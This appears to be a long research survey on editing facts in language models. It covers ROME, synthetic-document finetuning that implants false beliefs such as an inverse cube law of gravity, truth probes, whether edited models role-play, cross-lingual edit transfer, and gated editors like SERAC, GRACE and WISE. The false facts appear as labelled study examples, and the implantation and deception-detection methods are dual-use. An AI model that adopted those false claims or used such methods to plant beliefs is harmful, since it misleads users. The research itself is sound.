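A model is globally inconsistent if it puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when a prompt names the tower and in Paris when a prompt describes it. Many other failures on RippleEdits and MQuAKE are not inconsistencies. A model that answers "unknown", for example, only fails to draw a consequence of the edited fact, which is a failure of closure. Calling the Colosseum the famous tower in Rome is odd, but it doesn't contradict the edit, because Rome could have two famous towers. A low score on either test therefore doesn't measure how inconsistent a model is.

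Context-relative consistency would permit the conflict over the Eiffel Tower if naming and describing were separate contexts, and it is reasonable to treat them that way. Researchers can distinguish the two before they see any answers, and the way ROME works gives them a reason to do so. The distinction depends on wording, but that isn't a problem, since Lucille's access to the name Gretl also depended on how someone phrased the question.

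But each side of the line also needs a consistent body of information behind it. The directions past the Colosseum suggest that the naming side has one, because the model seems to have combined the tower's new location with other information about Rome. But in another of Thibodeau's examples, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome continued "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". Someone who merely believed that the Louvre was in Rome would not say that. The edit had made the word "Rome" more likely after "Louvre", whatever the sentence was about. He and colleagues likewise found that ROME's edits could make a model give the new answer to questions about something else.

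The answers are also inconsistent when prompts describe the subject instead of naming it. The old information explains why the model still names the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris, but not why it says the founder of Amazon speaks Spanish. The Eiffel Tower edit is better described as a changed response to a name, sometimes with changes to related knowledge, than as a new fragment of belief. Context-relative consistency therefore excuses few of these inconsistencies. A stricter test would include many questions of each kind and check whether the wrong answers agree with one another, which an accuracy score can't show.

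Some of the model's contradictions remain however the prompts are divided up. In one test, Thibodeau's edited model completed the sentence about the famous tower in Paris with "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." The prompt had only described the tower, but the model then wrote its name, which appears to have triggered the edit. Saying that the context changed halfway through the answer would bring back the triviality objection, because contexts would then change too easily. The contradiction is within a single answer, which fails both standards and would be useless to a tourist who asked for directions.

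Short tests are bad at finding contradictions like this. Gu and colleagues point out that the standard measures typically compare only the first word or word fragment of an answer with the correct one, so "Eiffel Tower" would pass before the model got to "Rome". *Long-form evaluation of model editing* tested edited models on longer passages, and its results were barely related to the standard short-answer scores.

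## A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law

SDF is more likely than ROME to produce a coherent body of information, because its training documents cover many of the new fact's consequences. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to teach a model that Newton discovered an inverse cube law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r³. The true law has r² in place of r³. If the distance between two bodies doubles, the pull between them drops to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one.

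This model used the false law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. The researchers describe the contrast in one sentence and print no transcript, so how to interpret it depends on their other experiments.

### Twenty-four false facts

The gravity law was one of 24 false facts, sorted into four grades by how plausible they were likely to seem to a model.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
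|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | An uprising against the Syrian government failed in December 2024 |

In most experiments, the researchers taught Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, one fact at a time. For each fact, another language model planned kinds of document, thought of ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them. The 40,000 documents came to about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost about 80 dollars. When the researchers kept the number of documents fixed but generated them from a larger number of distinct instructions, the model's answers to direct questions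 hardly changed, but it used the fact much more in indirectly related tasks.

They compared SDF with two other methods. One was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, and they used the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The other was AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method in the same family as ROME. Giving AlphaEdit up to 100 rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve its results.

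Slocum and colleagues wanted to measure belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it stuck to the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether its internal representation of the fact resembled that of a true statement.

### Cakes at 450°F

Another egregiously false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how generally the model applied it, the researchers made requests such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The higher temperature affects the budget only indirectly, by wearing out ovens sooner. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

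After both SDF and prompting, models applied the false facts to indirect questions like these, but after AlphaEdit they mostly did not. The cake belief also survived long reasoning. After SDF, Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Across six facts, none of the four ways of making it think for longer consistently weakened the false belief. It switched between the false and true answers partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. On egregious facts, it usually switched from the false answer to the true one.

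It would be tempting to conclude that the cake fact spread and the gravity fact did not. But the gravity fact spread too, and even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A more important difference may be how much else each fact contradicts. For a planet of mass m on a circular orbit around a star of mass M, the false law gives

GMm/r³ = mv²/r, so v = √(GM)/r and T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√(GM)

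where v is the planet's speed and T is the length of its year. The year therefore grows with the square of the distance. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if the Earth's year stays the same, Neptune's should last about 900 years. It actually lasts about 165. A model that used the inverse cube law and the real figure for Neptune in the same problem would contradict itself within one context.

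Slocum and colleagues anticipated this kind of difficulty. They generated the documents from a description that was partly meant to settle such questions, for instance whether the Earth's year changes or something keeps it the same. But a model has read about planetary orbits in so many places that no set of documents can revise everything it learned from them. The cake fact, by contrast, conflicts with many recipes but little else.

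### What criticism did

The researchers challenged the edited models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They had a second model argue against the false claim over four turns. They also showed the edited model an answer containing the claim, asked it to identify what was false, and then asked the original question again.

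The warning about false training reduced belief in SDF facts only slightly. Those facts also mostly survived the debate, though some egregious ones did less well. Prompted models often gave in. Criticism substantially reduced belief in egregious facts but had much less effect on plausible ones. In some cases the reduction was larger when the researchers attributed the text to a different model.

The published transcripts of these challenges concern Kansas, where voters rejected the amendment. The SDF model was given a text claiming that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. When asked what was false, it raised a muddled point about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model answered that voters had defeated it, with 59 per cent against. In the debate, the SDF model kept giving reasons why a narrow victory could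 have had immediate legal effects, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its story was inconsistent. There is no sign in the SDF model's answers of a second fragment containing the real result.

The gravity model seems to have kept the old information, but the evidence that criticism gives such information more influence is mixed. Slocum and colleagues asked the unedited Llama to rate the plausibility of each false fact from 1 to 10. These ratings correlated with belief after editing at 0.73 when the test was criticism, but at only 0.18 when it was an ordinary open-ended question. That would make sense if the edited model drew on older knowledge mainly when criticising. But another measure of plausibility, based on the probability the unedited model gave to the false answer, predicted both results about equally well (0.63 in each case).

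### Reading the model's activations

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and labels a statement true or false. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary probes on 200 statements unrelated to the implanted facts, then applied them to statements about those facts. The edit passes this test if a probe labels the false version true and the true version false.

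After SDF, the ordinary probes classified most of the implanted false facts as true, but not the most blatantly false ones. They also classified prompted false facts as true, even though prompted models readily abandoned those facts under pressure. A probe classifying a false fact as true is therefore poor evidence that the model believes it firmly.

The researchers also trained adversarial probes, which learn from implanted facts as well as ordinary ones. They used SDF to teach 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts on which they had not trained it. Each probe was trained on 59 of these facts and tested on the remaining one. Because some implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed merely by detecting which subjects had appeared in synthetic documents. The adversarial probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the events dated after the end of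 the training data and three of the five dated before it.

The two kinds of probe can give different results because they are trained to make different distinctions. An ordinary probe learns a single pattern that separates uncontroversial truths from falsehoods, and SDF can make a false statement match the pattern for truths. An adversarial probe is trained to find any pattern that still separates implanted falsehoods from truths, and that pattern need not represent disbelief. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, and one adversarial probe relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal. It also treated implanted falsehoods somewhat like hypothetical scenarios, which could be a sign of pretence.

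*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a probe can miss the truth even when a linear classifier could still recover it from the activations. If a probe is trained only on cases where the true answer is also the one the model was told to give, nobody can tell which of the two it has learned to detect.

Probes could still help test for fragments if researchers measured how the gravity model represents the inverse cube law both while it solves a problem and while it criticises a text. A reliable probe that classified the law as true in the first setting and false in the second would support the idea of two fragments. If it classified the law as false in both, pretence would be more likely. Slocum and colleagues repeated their ordinary probes with the warning about false training in the prompt. The warning changed the readings less for SDF facts than for prompted ones, but it was not a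 request for criticism.

Sutradhar and Roger examined SDF models with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while a model produced or processed an answer based on a false fact. The signal was about as low for false facts the models had been trained on as for true facts, but it was higher for other false facts. If the models were only pretending to believe what they had been taught, one would expect more signs of disbelief. Taking the same measurement on the gravity model while it criticised its own law would be more informative.

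### Fragments, role-play or a weak belief

The gravity model's behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The model might have two fragments, one with the false law for solving problems and one with the true law for judging texts. It might believe the true law throughout and answer as if the false one were true. Or it might believe the false law weakly and give it up under pressure. These explanations predict different results in certain tests, but nobody has reported those tests for the gravity model.

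| Test | Two fragments | Role-play | One weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it new physics problems and offer a reason to stop pretending | It still uses the false law | It switches to the true law | It switches only if the reason is also evidence against the law |
| Ask it to criticise a text that uses the true law | It accepts the true law | It accepts the true law if the request ends the pretence | It is likely to object to the true law |
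| Train it on more documents that use the false law in calculations | Its calculations change more than its criticism | It may play its part better | It defends the false law better in both tasks |

Several results count against role-play as a general account of SDF. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, and it tended to drop the pretence when a false answer would have harmed someone. SDF models kept to the false fact much more often in those cases, at least for subtle facts and events before the end of the training data. The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend, but the false belief disappeared once they removed the instructions.

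The evidence against role-play is weakest for egregiously false claims such as the inverse cube law. The reported difference in the harm test was for more plausible claims, and ordinary probes still classified the most egregious claims as false.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models that played historical figures such as Darwin. After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B defended the figure's outdated beliefs only 14 per cent of the time when told that many experts disagreed. It used them in further reasoning 35 per cent of the time. A probe's score for these beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A more thorough form of character training raised the rate of defence to 62 per cent, but the probe's score rose by only 0.12. A model can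 therefore defend a claim most of the time when challenged without representing it as much truer than before.

Behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model is pretending. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest that for current models there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about whether they are pretending. They also point out that a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes.

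The weak-belief explanation is simpler than it may look, because a request for criticism is evidence. In the published Kansas transcripts, the researchers told the model that the text came from a language model with some false beliefs. Suppose the gravity model gives the inverse cube law a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and that such a request for criticism is ten times as likely if the law is false as if it is true. The odds then drop to 4 to 10, a probability of about 0.29, so the model should reject the law. One body of belief could therefore produce both of the gravity model's answers. A belief held with a probability of 0.99 would survive the same request, dropping only to about 0.91.

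Some results fit this explanation well. Belief in egregious facts kept growing as the researchers added documents, long after belief in more plausible facts had levelled off on direct questions. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, repeating each one more often, belief in one egregious fact, about comments in computer code, fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

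The warning about false training had little effect, which is harder to explain because it should also be evidence against the law. Perhaps the warning was too vague, since it didn't mention gravity, whereas the text the model was asked to criticize states the law outright. Slocum and colleagues found a result that supports this idea. When they put a false fact into the system prompt of a model that had already learned it through SDF, belief in egregious facts dropped significantly, even though nobody had asked for criticism. Stating an implausible claim may be enough to prompt a model to compare it with everything else it knows.

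If so, the model would use the false law when it came up in a calculation and doubt it when someone stated it, so a boundary between solving problems and judging texts would be in the wrong place. This difference could still mark a boundary between two fragments, much as Lucille's access to the name Gretl depended on whether someone had just said it. But the model could equally hold a single weak belief in the law and doubt it only when a statement draws attention to it. On the present evidence, a weak belief explains the gravity model's behavior at least as well as two fragments do, and role-play remains possible.

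Other work gives more direct evidence that access to an SDF fact can depend on the task. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated the new belief when asked but often did not use it in later tasks. Those tasks did not obviously challenge the belief, so weakness under challenge does not explain the gap. The experiments used roughly 4,600 documents per belief, far fewer than the 40,000 in the gravity experiment, and the models may have learned to repeat the belief before learning to apply it. A model can also fail to apply a belief without acting on its opposite.

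### Grafting a belief from an earlier checkpoint

SDF normally changes a model that developers have already trained to be an assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, instead train a base model, a saved version from before that stage, and transfer the resulting change in its parameters to the assistant. They call this grafting. If θ stands for a model's parameters and Δ for the change that SDF makes to the base model, then

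θ(grafted) = θ(assistant) + Δ = θ(base) + Δ + [θ(assistant) − θ(base)]

As the right-hand side shows, grafting approximates a model that learned the new fact before its assistant training, without repeating that training.

In tests of five false facts on Qwen3-14B, grafting produced slightly weaker beliefs than ordinary SDF (82 against 93 out of 100) but did much less damage to the model's ability to tell what is real. In a separate experiment, Nutter and colleagues used documents about invented organisations and products to give models unusual habits, such as promoting themselves. Grafted versions of Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher for believing that the invented things existed (98 against 95 per cent) but far lower for showing the habit (43 against 75). A second stage of training almost closed the gap in habit scores. Believing in an invented company is different from having a habit,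 so these results don't show that the models were fragmented, but they do show that a model can score highly for belief on one test and show much weaker behaviour on another.

Grafting the gravity law could help explain the split. If assistant training taught the model to distrust claims it is asked to criticise, a grafted model should still reject the law when asked to criticise it. If the split arises because ordinary SDF interferes with assistant training, grafting should reduce the split.

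### Should criticism mend the split?

Both standards of consistency apply to what the model believes, so whether it meets them depends on which explanation is right. If the gravity model has two fragments, it is globally inconsistent. It meets the context-relative standard only if each fragment is consistent in itself, and the orbit of Neptune makes that doubtful for the fragment with the false law. If the model is playing along, it believes the true law throughout, and using the false one does not make its beliefs inconsistent, just as reciting lines does not make an actor's beliefs inconsistent. If it has a weak belief and revises it in response to the request for criticism, it may meet both standards, just as a person can change an answer after hearing new evidence without being inconsistent.

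If there really are two fragments, a request for criticism seems an ideal occasion for defragmentation, because the model has the false law in front of it and uses the true one to judge it. After calling the law false, the model should not use that law in the next calculation in the same conversation. By then both pieces of information guide one task, so even the context-relative standard forbids the contradiction. Slocum and colleagues' test partly checks for this by asking the original question again after the criticism. For egregious facts, the new answers were much less likely to fit the false belief. As with the Messi edit, the repair would not normally outlast the conversation.

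Whether the repair should be permanent depends on why developers made the edit. They have no reason to preserve a false law of gravity that they introduced by mistake, but if they introduced it for an experiment, they might prefer the model to keep it when criticized until the experiment is over.

A request for criticism also isn't a reliable sign that something is wrong. If it were enough to make a model abandon a belief, any user could undo a correct change to a drug dose by asking what was false about it. In another of Slocum and colleagues' tests, a web search that contradicted the implanted fact substantially reduced an SDF model's belief in it. But for most kinds of fact, a search that supported the false fact swayed the unedited model about as much. The models were responding to whatever the search returned, true or not. Criticism should therefore lead a model to compare the reasons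 for each version, for instance by checking the law against the known length of Neptune's year. That comparison should lead it to keep the corrected drug dose and reject the inverse cube law.

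## One fact in several languages and formats

Unedited models can also produce a fact in answer to one prompt and fail to produce it for another, so some of the divisions found in edited models probably existed before the edit. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trace such divisions to training. The training text may state the same fact in English and Swahili, or in an encyclopedia article and a quiz. A model could store the fact once or learn it separately for each language or format. Howe and Wingate call separate learning compartmentalization, and they built an artificial case to measure its harmful effects.

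### Copies of English with no words in common

A language model reads text as numbered tokens. Howe and Wingate took a vocabulary of V = 16,384 tokens and made up to eight copies of it. Token t in copy j, counting from 0, gets the number jV + t, so if "apple" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 16,884 in the second. They encoded an equal share of web text in each copy. The copies have the same grammar and facts, but nothing at the start of training indicates that tokens 500 and 16,884 mean the same thing. A model could discover the match and learn English once, or it could learn English separately for each copy.

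They trained models with between about 1 million and 1 billion parameters and measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. With eight copies, a model with 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many training steps to reach a loss of 4.5 as with one. This doesn't prove that the model shared anything between copies. Each copy gets an eighth of the text, but a step with eight times as much text is rarely eight times as useful, so a model that shared nothing could also need fewer than 8 times as many steps.

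Longer training did not close the gap. Models with more copies levelled off at a higher loss, which suggests that the copies were competing for space in the parameters. A model with two vocabularies learned English as efficiently as a model with one when the second vocabulary contained only random tokens, but less efficiently when it contained English or Russian.

Models with several vocabularies learned as efficiently as models with one when all copies of a word started with the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. Howe and Wingate also duplicated the vocabulary of a trained one-vocabulary model and recovered its original performance with only 2 per cent more training. A model can therefore share what it learns between copies, but ordinary training from a random start doesn't produce this sharing.

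The obvious remedy is to show the model that the copies correspond, so the researchers added training examples that gave the same passage in two copies, one after the other. The models soon predicted the second version almost perfectly, so they had learned to translate. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, the translation pairs did not reduce the loss on ordinary text until there were eight copies. In the largest model with eight copies, the loss was 0.35 to 0.44 above the one-vocabulary level when translation pairs made up a quarter of the data or less, and 0.19 to 0.24 above it when they made up half. With two copies, adding more translation pairs slightly increased the loss.

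So a model can translate between two fragments without merging them. *PolyFact* (2026) similarly reports that, for real languages, further training on parallel texts may improve translation without improving the recall of facts.

### Facts that stay in one language

Loss measures prediction in general. To test facts, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 of them, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They put each fact into the training text a chosen number of times in each of two languages, A and B, and fitted the equation

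accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B count how often the fact appeared in each language. Their score, 100 × β_B/β_A, gives the value of an appearance in B as a percentage of an appearance in A, and they averaged it over both directions.

For English and Arabic, a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9 per cent and one with 7 billion scored 5.9 per cent. For the smaller model, reading a fact a hundred times in one language helped in the other about as much as reading it there once. For two copies of English with separate vocabularies, the scores were slightly below zero at both sizes, which means no sharing. Giving the copies identical starting embeddings raised the score to 78.6 per cent, so Howe and Wingate's remedy may work less completely for facts than it did for loss. When Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one,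 keeping the Arabic word order, the small model's score rose to 12.6 per cent. With a shuffled dictionary, it was 3.0 per cent. Separate vocabularies are therefore part of the problem for real languages, but most of the gap remains without them.

Commercial models do much better. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. A typical question is which actor usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. When Gemini 2.0 Pro, a leading model in early 2025, answered correctly in the original language, it could also answer in another language 65.0 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 23.5 per cent for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100 per cent for German facts in Indonesian, and was generally higher between languages that share a script.

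When the researchers put the source article in the prompt, in its original language, the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94.3 per cent of the questions correctly, so poor comprehension does not explain the failures. However, some of the facts probably also appeared in other languages outside Wikipedia, so the 65 per cent may overstate real transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian text used to further train an English model, and found very little transfer from English to Persian.

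### Articles, questions and reversed sentences

Howe and Wingate also cite evidence from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) that leading models can recite facts in an encyclopedia setting but not in question answering. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage, or answer a question placed after it, more than half the time. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two of which asked for the fact's subject instead of its object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they did not know roughly a quarter to a third. With reasoning, this fell to 11 or 12 per cent.

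This supports a narrower claim than Howe and Wingate make. A question placed after the passage counted towards storage, so the question format can't be the obstacle. A model could also fail the test for knowledge by missing only the reversed questions. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, but reversing them did. Among facts it had stored, GPT-5 knew 82.9 per cent when asked direct questions (such as where Oasis played their first gig) and 74 per cent when asked reversed ones (such as which band played its first gig at that club).

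The difference is a mild form of the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues' 2023 name for the failure of models trained on "A is B" to infer "B is A". Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the answer was among several options, so the models could recognise answers they could not recall. Lucille, too, could recognise the name Gretl but not recall it. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

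These failures are only gaps, but an edit can turn a gap into a contradiction, because the model may still give the old answer wherever the edit has no effect. An edit can also reveal separately stored copies of a fact that used to produce the same answer. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that when a model gives the same answer in two languages, it has often stored the fact twice.

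### Editing in one language and asking in another

Researchers generally want an edit made in one language to carry over to other languages. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) states this aim formally. After the edit, the model should give the translated new answer when asked the same question in another language, and it should keep its old answers to unrelated questions in that language.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested how far weight edits fall short of this. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English with AlphaEdit, then asked about the edited facts in five languages. The table shows the results. Its last column converts their average change in log-probability into odds, so a factor of 2 means the new answer became twice as likely relative to the old one.

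| Language of the question | Edits after which the new answer was likelier than the old | Factor by which the odds of the new answer rose |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | about 2,600 |
| German | 89.6% | about 100 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 1.2 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 1.2 |

The percentages alone make transfer look better than it was. Even a model with no information about a fact in Urdu might favor the new answer about half the time, and the odds show that the edit changed little in the last three languages. Results varied a good deal between models. In Gemma-3-4B, the same method shifted answers strongly in all five languages, but it failed even in English with another set of facts.

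The scores in *CLM-Bench* need similar care, because they may overstate how well edits transfer between languages. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, a relative of ROME. English edits scored 75.5 per cent on English questions and 44.4 per cent on Chinese ones, while Chinese edits scored 63.2 per cent in Chinese and 19.6 per cent in English. With another method, PMET, the model scored about 42 or 43 per cent in Chinese and just under 20 per cent in English, whichever language the edits were in. A model may get these scores even when an edit has had no effect, so there is little sign that MEMIT's edits transferred in either direction.

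ROME's formula helps explain the failures, since a prompt whose key is less like the edited key gets less of the push towards the new answer. Verma and colleagues found that translated versions of the prompt got, on average, 0.21 of the push in German, 0.09 in Chinese, 0.03 in Hindi and 0.02 in Urdu.

The push may also point the wrong way. Let r₁ be the change that the English edit writes, and r₂ the change that an edit in the other language would have written. They split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it, r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥. If α is the fraction of the push that gets through, the distance g between the change needed and the change delivered satisfies

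|g|²/|r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|²/|r₁|²

For German, γ was 0.47, α was 0.21 and |r⊥|/|r₁| was 0.91, so the two terms are about 0.07 and 0.83. More than nine-tenths of the squared gap lay in directions that an English edit could not supply, however strongly it came through. Extra training to make the languages' keys more alike raised the Hindi fraction from 0.03 to 0.62, but the success rate of ROME edits in Hindi rose only from 49.6 to 50.2 per cent.

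Much of this mismatch also occurs within English. In a comparison of 21 facts, the part at right angles averaged 0.83 for both reversed English sentences and German translations, so by this measure they were equally far from the edit. English paraphrases were closer, averaging 0.72.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, reached a similar conclusion by looking for the neurons, or single units of the network, that respond to each wording of a fact. For 77 per cent of facts, Llama-3-8B relied on largely different neurons for different wordings. Erasing such a fact through the neurons for one wording had a success score of only 0.34 out of 1 on that wording, and 0.04 on the others. A model that answers consistently across wordings before an edit may therefore keep its old answers to the other wordings when one is edited.

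### Should a language count as a context?

If the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, "Messi plays for Inter Miami" and its Urdu translation have the same content, because they are true in the same worlds. Suppose a model with the Messi edit gives Messi's club as Inter Miami in English and Paris Saint-Germain in Urdu. Its two fragments have the same subject matter but differ in how a user reaches them, as a phone book sorted by name differs from one sorted by number.

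Two of the philosophical defences of fragmentation therefore help little here. Yalcin treats beliefs as relative to questions, but a question and its translation are the same question. Stalnaker explained some failures as ignorance of what sentences mean, and someone who can't read Urdu could reject an Urdu sentence while believing what it says. That explanation doesn't apply to a model that answers correctly from an article in another language.

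Language still qualifies as a context, because researchers can identify the language of a question before they see the answer and use it to predict that answer. An access table for an edited model could have a row for Urdu. Some rows would be less separate than others, because Llama's answers to German questions largely followed the English edit. We know little about how coherent the answers in each row are, because these experiments mostly tested the edited fact and not its consequences. If the Urdu answers agree with one another, the model meets the context-relative standard and fails only the global one.

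That verdict is too lenient for most edits. If developers correct a drug dose in English, a nurse who asks in Urdu needs the same correction, because the safe dose doesn't depend on language. Language can legitimately affect what someone is asking. A request for "the emergency number" in Italian may well concern Italy, but once the country is clear, the number should be the same in every language. Facts about words are a different kind of exception, as when an edit changes how a model spells something in English.

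We can reasonably treat language as a context when describing what a model does, but a change of language is rarely a good reason for an edit not to apply. Context-relative consistency can't settle by itself whether an edit should apply in every language, but it rules out some conflicts between languages. If an English-speaking doctor asks the model to explain a dose and write a leaflet about it in Urdu, both languages serve one task, so giving a different dose in each would violate even the context-relative standard.

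### Paying for the same fact twice

Cherniak's compartments save effort because they group related beliefs together. A model that learns one fact separately in each language gets none of that benefit, because it needs additional training text and parameters for each language.

Different formats can cause the same loss within one language. Howe and Wingate trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model that saw only biographies recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts when continuing a biography. Adding the same facts as questions and answers reduced this to 18.8 per cent, although the model answered almost all the questions correctly. Giving each format its own vocabulary reduced the interference between them and raised recall in biographies to 51.5 per cent, still far below the recall of the model trained only on biographies.

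Hu and colleagues found that making each edit in both Chinese and English worked about as well in Llama-3-8B as editing in each language alone, and the combined change to the parameters was close to the sum of the two separate changes. Developers can therefore correct a fact one language at a time. But if a model serves 12 languages and needs a separate edit for each of the sentence's two directions, correcting one dose takes 24 edits, and each later correction to that dose takes another 24.

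A model could instead consult several languages before it answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that this can narrow the gap in recall. After an edit in English alone, however, the model might recall the old dose in 11 languages and the new one only in English. A majority vote would then undo the correction, so the model would need some other way to tell which dose is current.

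## Edits that apply only behind a gate or a tag

Some limits on an edit are unintended, as when an edit made in English fails to carry over to Urdu. Since 2022, researchers have also built systems that limit edits on purpose. Some use a gate, a calculation run on each prompt to check whether the edit is relevant. Others use a tag, a marked section of the prompt where a developer writes a fact the model should treat as true.

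These systems come closer than ROME to giving a model fragments by design, because someone can state the condition for using the edit before seeing any answers. But a fragment must also contain a consistent body of information, and some of these systems store little more than a single answer behind the gate or tag.

### Three early gates

Mitchell and colleagues introduced SERAC in 2022. It leaves the original model alone and stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a prompt x arrives, a scope classifier g estimates, for every stored edit, the probability that x is in its scope. The system picks the edit with the highest probability, z\*. If that probability is at least one half, a second model h reads the edit and the prompt together and writes the answer. Otherwise the original model f answers:

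answer(x) = h(z\*, x) if g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

The researchers trained the classifier on pairs of edits and prompts labelled as in scope or out of scope. In a hard question-answering test with ten edits at once, SERAC answered 91.3 per cent of in-scope questions correctly, compared with 51.5 per cent for the best rival. Most of its errors came from the classifier, which was right 85.5 per cent of the time on the hardest in-scope questions, while the second model was right 98.7 per cent of the time. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6 per cent of the out-of-scope claims that looked relevant to an edit.

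GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Aging with GRACE*, needs no labelled examples of scope. It attaches a codebook to one layer of the network. Each entry has a key kᵢ, which is the activation that the edit's prompt produced just before that layer, and a value vᵢ, which replaces the layer's output and makes the model give the new answer. Each entry also has a radius εᵢ. If q is the activation for a new prompt, kᵢ is the nearest key and d is the distance between them, then

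layer output = vᵢ if d(q, kᵢ) < εᵢ, and the usual output otherwise

A new edit changes the codebook in one of three ways:

1. If its prompt is far from every key, GRACE adds an entry with a standard starting radius.
2. If its prompt is near a key that has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius.
3. If its prompt is near a key that has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

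The last rule has an odd result if developers correct a drug dose and later correct it again with the same prompt. The distance between the two keys is zero, so both radii become zero. A prompt must be closer to a key than that key's radius, so neither entry can ever apply, and the published algorithm, followed literally, would bring back the original dose. A programmer could easily add an exception, but the rules have no way to record that a newer answer replaces an older one.

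In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) copied one matrix W from a feedforward block and made all their edits in the copy, W′, which they call a side memory. For each prompt, a router measures how much the copy would change the block's output:

s(x) = ‖a(x)(W′ − W)‖

Here a(x) is the activation that the matrix receives. The system uses W′ if s(x) > ε and W otherwise, where ε is the lowest score among the prompts of all edits so far. During editing, training pushes the scores of the edits' prompts up and those of unrelated text down.

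All the edits therefore share one threshold. Suppose three edits' prompts score 9, 7 and 5, so the threshold ε is 5. If an unrelated question scores 4, the system answers it from W. But if a fourth edit's prompt scores only 3, the threshold falls to 3, and the system answers the same question from the side memory. Training is supposed to keep unrelated questions well below the threshold, but one weakly stored edit can still lower it enough to send them to the side memory.

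### What later gates changed

GRACE's main weakness is that its gate rarely opens when the edited prompt is reworded. In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) compared GRACE with WISE and their own system on Llama-3-8B. The table gives scores out of 1.

| System | Edited prompts after 1,000 edits | Rewordings after 1,000 edits | Edited prompts after 15,000 edits | Rewordings after 15,000 edits |
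|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| WISE | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

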